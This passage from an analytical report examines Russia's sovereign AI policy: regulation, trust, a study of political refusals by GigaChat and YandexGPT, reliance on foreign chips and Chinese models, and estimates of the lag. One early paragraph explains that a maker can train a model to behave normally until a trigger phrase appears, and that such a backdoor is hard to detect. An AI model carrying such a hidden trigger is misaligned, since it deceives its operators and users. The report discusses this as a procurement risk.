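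Regulators therefore also limit how people use a system. An order from FSTEC, the Russian information-security regulator, took effect on 1 March 2026 and requires operators of state information systems to restrict the form or topics of queries to AI services and to set criteria for spotting unreliable answers. These limits work equally well for domestic and foreign models.

Origin matters to trust in one respect. A model's maker can train it to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and inspecting billions of parameters does not reliably reveal such a backdoor. A developer who controls the whole process can at least examine the data and code. This is a good argument for requiring reproducibility, and it supports Putin's worry about covert use. But the concern also applies to Russian suppliers, because a ministry that rents access to a closed model from Sber cannot inspect it any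 better than a closed foreign model.

The drafts of March and May 2026 treated trusted models as a separate category, and the March version included a register of them. The government removed the category in June. Kasperskaya objected that the law contained no safeguards for trustworthiness and security. Her objection is slightly too harsh, because developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep enough technical documentation for others to assess the risks. But the criteria for the two statuses include no independent security test, and a state check on moral values can't replace one. This gap may close, since Izvestia reported plans for common tests of AI models, and Firm.One noted that officials were still working on other bills about the safe use of AI.

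### Whose trust?

A model that officials trust not to embarrass them may not give citizens full answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ghent University in Belgium, provides evidence on this. It compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, including GigaChat Max Preview and YandexGPT 4 Lite. The study used a dataset of 156,486 answers to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. Each model had answered in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. Another language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and marked 3.3%, or about 5,200, as refusals. It marked 8.8% as hallucinations, which the researchers did not count as censorship.

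GigaChat and YandexGPT stood out for their high refusal rates. Both refused very often in Russian, and most often when the question concerned someone born in Russia. Many of their refusals were identical, which suggests that a separate filter had replaced the model's own answer. YandexGPT also gave many refusals in varied wording. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, son of the former American president, it replied that the internet had many sites on the topic and offered a search link.

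The researchers also counted silent omissions, where a model left out an accusation or point of praise that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. YandexGPT and the American model Claude both had high omission rates, and both gave relatively short answers. Most models on the panel were Western, which may make non-Western ones look worse. This evidence is weak, as the researchers largely acknowledge.

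Lack of information doesn't easily explain the refusals, because everyone on the list has a Wikipedia article in all six languages, and Russian models should have more information about prominent Russians than about foreigners. Noels and colleagues could not establish whether the refusals were intentional, and they tested versions from around late 2024, so the rates may have changed since. American companies filter answers too. Google's Gemini, with its default safety settings, had the highest refusal rate among the Western models and refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

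Mishustin argued in February 2024 that GigaChat and ChatGPT embody different worldviews, with "a different understanding of good and evil", because a model reflects the data and the country it comes from. He concluded that Russia should use models that match its national interest, according to TASS's *Russia's GigaChat, Western ChatGPT reflect divergent worldviews* (2024). Grigorenko similarly defended the values requirement in the 2026 law, saying it was important "to give Russian AI its own color", Interfax reported.

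They have a point about training data, since no model is neutral. But a different worldview would produce different answers, and the Ghent researchers mostly measured a lack of answers. A civil servant who asks a model to summarise complaints about a governor can see a refusal but not an omission, and a test of loyalty to official values could reward the omission. The researchers favour investment in "indigenous AI systems" because they want users to have a choice between models with different outlooks. A rule that allows only approved models in schools and government offices would take that choice away.

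## Reliance on foreign chips, models and data

In March 2024 Chernyshenko said that Russia was relying on AI to be the main driver of its technological independence over the next few years, according to TASS's *Russia one top 10 countries for AI use* (2024). But Russian developers train their models mostly on American chips, often start from Chinese models, and use a great deal of foreign text.

### The electronics plan

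In the spring of 2022 the government set aside 3.2 trillion roubles to develop Russian electronics by 2030, with Chernyshenko and Yuri Borisov overseeing the work. It planned to spend 1.14 trillion of this on redesigning foreign products and moving their production to Russia and China, CNA reported. It also wanted Russian factories to make chips with a 90-nanometre process, and later a 28-nanometre one. CNA put the budget for this chipmaking at 420 million roubles, but it may have meant 420 billion, since 420 million is only about a ten-thousandth of the total.

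A chip's nanometre number once described the size of its smallest features, but now mainly labels a generation of technology. Smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area. The leading factories had reached 4 nanometres by 2022. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre GPU, from 2015, has 8 billion transistors, while the 7-nanometre A100 has 54 billion. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, Russia could not have made anything close to the A100.

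The plan to move processor production to China seems to have failed. Taiwan banned exports of practically all modern processors to Russia in June 2022, and more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal chips remained there, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The government then looked into using the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling to risk American sanctions. Shadayev admitted in December 2022 that Russia owned the designs but had no factory that could produce them. Baikal and Elbrus are general-purpose processors, so they would not have replaced GPUs anyway.

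Citing a January 2025 press report, Sokolov writes in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that Russian industry still only hoped to master 28-nanometre chip production by 2030. By the time of that report, Borisov's deadline for "100% import substitution" had passed. Borisov had left the government in July 2022, and Chernyshenko had lost most of the digital portfolio in 2024.

### The supercomputer ranking

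Chernyshenko claimed in February 2024 that Russia was among the top ten countries for total supercomputer power, and the economy ministry repeated the claim in March. Neither named a ranking in the reported remarks. Such claims are usually based on TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the 500 fastest machines that submit a result.

The latest TOP500 list at the time does not seem to support him. The 500 machines on the November 2023 list had a combined speed of 7,010 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2023). Russia had seven machines on the list that year, against Brazil's nine, according to the IREG Observatory. Yandex's three had a combined speed of 50 petaflops, and the other four brought the Russian total to about 74, or 1% of the list's combined speed.

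The United States, Japan, Finland, Italy and Spain each had a single machine faster than all seven Russian machines combined. China, Germany, France and South Korea also had higher totals, so Russia ranked tenth at best, and Britain and Saudi Arabia were probably ahead too. The claim fits the November 2021 list better, because the Yandex machines had just been added and the worldwide total was less than half as large.

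A place in the top ten would reveal little about AI in any case. TOP500 ranks machines by a test that uses 64-bit numbers, whereas developers train AI models with shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Frontier, the American machine then in first place, ran 8.3 times faster on a mixed-precision test than on the TOP500 test. Japan's Fugaku ran only 4.5 times faster, and Finland's LUMI overtook it on the mixed-precision test. A Chinese machine with domestic chips took first place in June 2026, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reported that experts saw this more as a show of self-sufficiency than of strength in AI. The list also leaves out any cluster whose owner doesn't submit a result, so Russia may have more computing power than the list shows.

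### Imported GPUs and Nvidia's software

The three fastest Russian machines on the list depend on foreign chips. Yandex built them with Nvidia A100s before the sanctions and can no longer order replacements from Nvidia. In October 2026 it began moving the machines to new sites after drone attacks on its data centres, according to CNews's *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026). Yandex said the machines were undamaged and would return to service, but gave no date.

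Russian companies still obtain newer chips. In December 2025 the manufacturer Delta Computers presented the Delta Sprut XL as the country's most powerful AI platform. Its datasheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 GPUs, all of which the sanctions ban from export to Russia. Sokolov, a military analyst in Kyiv, concludes that the chips are smuggled. The datasheet gives only the machine's capacity, so it doesn't show how many H200s have reached Russia. Delta's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, admitted in May 2025 that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips." He said the company's own contribution was the engineering around them, which fits more GPUs onto a board.

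The Russia Program notes that buying equipment through intermediaries makes it more expensive and its supply less reliable. Developers also struggle to find sites for the equipment. In November 2024 large banks, including Sber, reported that finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre around Moscow or St Petersburg could take up to three years.

These costs seem to conflict with Chernyshenko's remark in November 2026 that AI was becoming cheaper. The cloud provider MWS Cloud estimated that deploying a leading language model in Russia cost 38.8 million roubles on average in the summer of 2026, up from 13.7 million in 2025, according to CNews's *В России зафиксирован почти трехкратный рост стоимости внедрения ИИ* (2026). Both claims could be right, because Chernyshenko was talking about the cost of using a comparable model, while the leading models of 2026 may need more hardware than those of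 2025. MWS Cloud also has an interest in the comparison, since it rents out computing power to companies that don't want to buy their own.

Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, are the obvious alternative for Sber and other Russian developers, but Nvidia's CUDA software makes switching hard. When a developer trains a model with PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch relies on Nvidia libraries that don't run on Ascend chips. These include CUDA libraries tuned for Nvidia's GPUs, which do the heavy calculations, and other libraries that transfer the results between thousands of chips.

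Huawei has its own equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, called CANN, and an adapter for PyTorch, so simple programs need few changes. But large developers write custom code for the slowest steps, which they would have to rewrite and test. They would also have to work out why a long training run on unfamiliar chips crashes or gives slightly different results. Running a finished model is much easier, so a Russian company could move that work to Chinese chips first and keep its Nvidia GPUs for training.

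Taken literally, Chernyshenko's call in April 2026 for models developed without regard to foreign algorithm libraries would rule out CUDA. Nvidia's GPUs are of little use for training without it, so developers would need new chips as well as new software. The call would also rule out CANN, which is foreign too.

### Chinese models under Russian names

Research for this report found no remark by Chernyshenko specifically about Chinese models. In April 2026 he demanded a full domestic cycle of development, which would rule out building on Chinese models, though the research competition he announced in 2024 did not rule it out.

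In late 2024 T-Bank, a large private bank, released T-lite and T-Pro, which it made by training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 further on Russian web pages, books, code and its own data. It based T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen 3. The bank says adapting an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training one from scratch, The Russia Program reports. At that rate, a developer that lost access to new open-weight models would have to pay up to ten times as much to produce its next model.

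In September 2026 Yandex presented Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it says it developed from scratch without foreign components, according to CNews's *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ* (2026). That claim almost certainly does not cover the chips. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, as does Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Next, released a year earlier. Yandex may have followed a published design, but the match is not evidence that it used Alibaba's weights.

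A model of this kind is within reach of a Russian company. In the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, $N$ stands for the parameters in use, so training on 15 trillion tokens would take

$$C \approx 6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 2.7 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A cluster of 2,000 A100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish in about 13 days. In practice it would take longer, because such models use chips less efficiently and developers run many experiments before the final training. Yandex's real number of tokens may also differ. Still, The Russia Program goes too far when it claims that Russian companies can adapt models but cannot train them from scratch. It also says that Sber's models are "reportedly" based on Chinese ones, whereas Sber's developers acknowledge a borrowed design, not borrowed weights.

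### Has dependence moved to China?

The Russia Program argues that Russia has replaced its dependence on the United States with dependence on China. Developers who build on Qwen or DeepSeek learn their tools, write documentation for them and share improvements, so switching becomes harder every month. They also take on Chinese technical standards and whatever political limits the makers have trained into the model. The pattern extends beyond AI. In a 2024 study by K2 Cyber Security, 30% of companies said import substitution had in practice meant moving from Western to Chinese software.

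The same article contains the best reply, which is that nobody can switch off a model with open weights, so the comparison with the old dependence on the United States is misleading. The article is also written to persuade Washington to release more open American models, and stressing China's influence helps that case.

But the reply covers only models that Russians have already downloaded, and users of those models fall further behind with each new release they cannot get. China therefore has little power over the Russian AI in use now, but it can make replacing that AI considerably more expensive.

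China took a step towards using that power on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would have these effects:

| Way of obtaining Chinese AI | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights, code or papers already public | Exempt |
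| New open-source exports of listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| Use through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Deployment of a restricted model abroad | Controlled |

So the Qwen models that Yandex and T-Bank have used would remain available, but a future release could depend on a licence. The other options suit Russia badly. A ministry could use a closed Chinese model over the internet, but its queries would leave the country. Running the same model in a Russian data centre would keep the queries in Russia, but the Chinese supplier might need permission to provide it.

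The draft does not target Russia, and China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Officials' queries and foreign texts

No statement by Chernyshenko was found on either of the two main worries about data. One is that officials disclose secrets to foreign companies when they use foreign models. In December 2025 the entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov told Putin's human rights council that officials relied on Western models for daily tasks because they were better, and that this would inevitably leak state secrets. According to Sokolov, Putin acknowledged the risks but said that AI adoption was irreversible and needed strict human control.

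Chatbot users send the full text of each query, such as a draft order an official pastes in, to the provider's servers, where the provider may store it, read it or train on it. This risk depends on where the model runs rather than who made it. If a ministry runs Qwen on its own server, Alibaba receives nothing unless the surrounding software sends it data. Russia's rule that sovereign and national models must process queries in Russian data centres addresses this directly.

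If Ashmanov is right that officials choose Western models for their quality, they will switch to an official Russian model only if it is good enough. A ban could push them to use foreign chatbots on their own phones, where the ministry cannot see what they send.

The other worry is that a model trained mostly on foreign texts takes on foreign values, as Putin has argued. In December 2025 the nationalist businessman Konstantin Malofeev called for a sovereign AI trained on Orthodox texts, the *Domostroi* (a 16th-century set of household rules) and the works of the philosopher Alexander Dugin. These texts would have little effect in the main stage of training, because a long book has perhaps 300,000 tokens, or one fifty-millionth of a 15-trillion-token dataset. They would matter much more in the later, smaller stages, when developers teach a model how to answer. Those stages are also cheap,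 and developers can carry them out on a Chinese model, so the concern about values does not by itself require training from scratch.

The language of a text also doesn't determine its values. Russian makes up about 6% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that T-Bank also used, and English more than 40%. The Russian share includes text by the government's critics as well as its supporters. A better reason to collect more domestic text is to improve the quality of the model's language, especially for smaller peoples. In 2022 Sber's subsidiary SberDevices presented mGPT, which could write in 61 languages, including Tatar and Yakut. The subsidiary's chief executive said many of these languages had never had a generative model before.

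### How far behind are Russian models?

Since September 2026, several Russian executives and officials have publicly estimated the lag. Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) gives Gref's figures. Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (Фещук, 2026) gives those of Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber. The magazine Profil and the agency Prime reported Shadayev's two estimates.

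| Date | Speaker | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI centre at HSE University | 3–5 years behind the United States and China in generative AI |
| 24 September 2026 | Gref, Sber | About 6 months behind China, which is about as far behind the United States |
| 29 September 2026 | Krainov, Yandex | No figure reported; expects unequal computing power to hold Russia back |
| 9 October 2026 | Frolov, Sber | About 6 months behind China and 12 behind the best American models |
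| 12 November 2026 | Shadayev | Large models 6–12 months behind foreign ones |
| 26 November 2026 | Shadayev | 6–8 months behind the leading models |

For a given test, the lag $L$ at time $t$ is the number of months since the leader first reached the score that the best Russian model has now:

$$F(t-L) = R(t)$$

where $F$ is the leader's best score and $R$ the Russian one. The answer depends heavily on the test. If both models get nearly everything right on simple questions, the test cannot detect a lag, though the same two models may be a year apart in programming. Shadayev made a similar distinction on 26 November, when he said that Russian models met the market's expectations for basic functions but trailed the most advanced ones.

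No speaker is reported to have named a test, so outsiders cannot check the figures. Sber's two executives agree, but their company sells the models. Shadayev's range narrowed within two weeks, perhaps because he was comparing different models. Yandex says its new model does well in mathematics, programming and Russian, but that does not show how it compares with the leading models.

The HSE estimate, which Sokolov cites, must measure something broader than the quality of models, and it makes more sense if it also covers chips, investment and research. Read literally, it would put the newest GigaChat in December 2025 at or below the level of the first ChatGPT, released about three years earlier. That is implausible because GigaChat's developers had taken ideas from DeepSeek V3, which was then a year old. Tortoise Media's 2024 Global AI Index likewise combined implementation, innovation and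 investment when it ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries.

Sber and Yandex blame the lag on limited computing power. Gref said that Chinese developers can try more designs, settings and training methods in parallel and so find the good ones sooner. He feared the lag would persist, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported. Participants at the conference where Krainov spoke expected the lag to grow, according to BFM.ru.

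Frolov sees an advantage in being behind, because Russian developers can skip the leaders' failed experiments and spend far less. He said Russia should work on its own problems, such as its regulations and minority languages, instead of trying to beat anyone "in a vacuum". Oreshkin similarly replied to Gref that how people use a model matters more than its size. Both arguments hold for routine office work. But the savings Frolov describes depend on the leaders continuing to publish what worked, which Russia cannot control.
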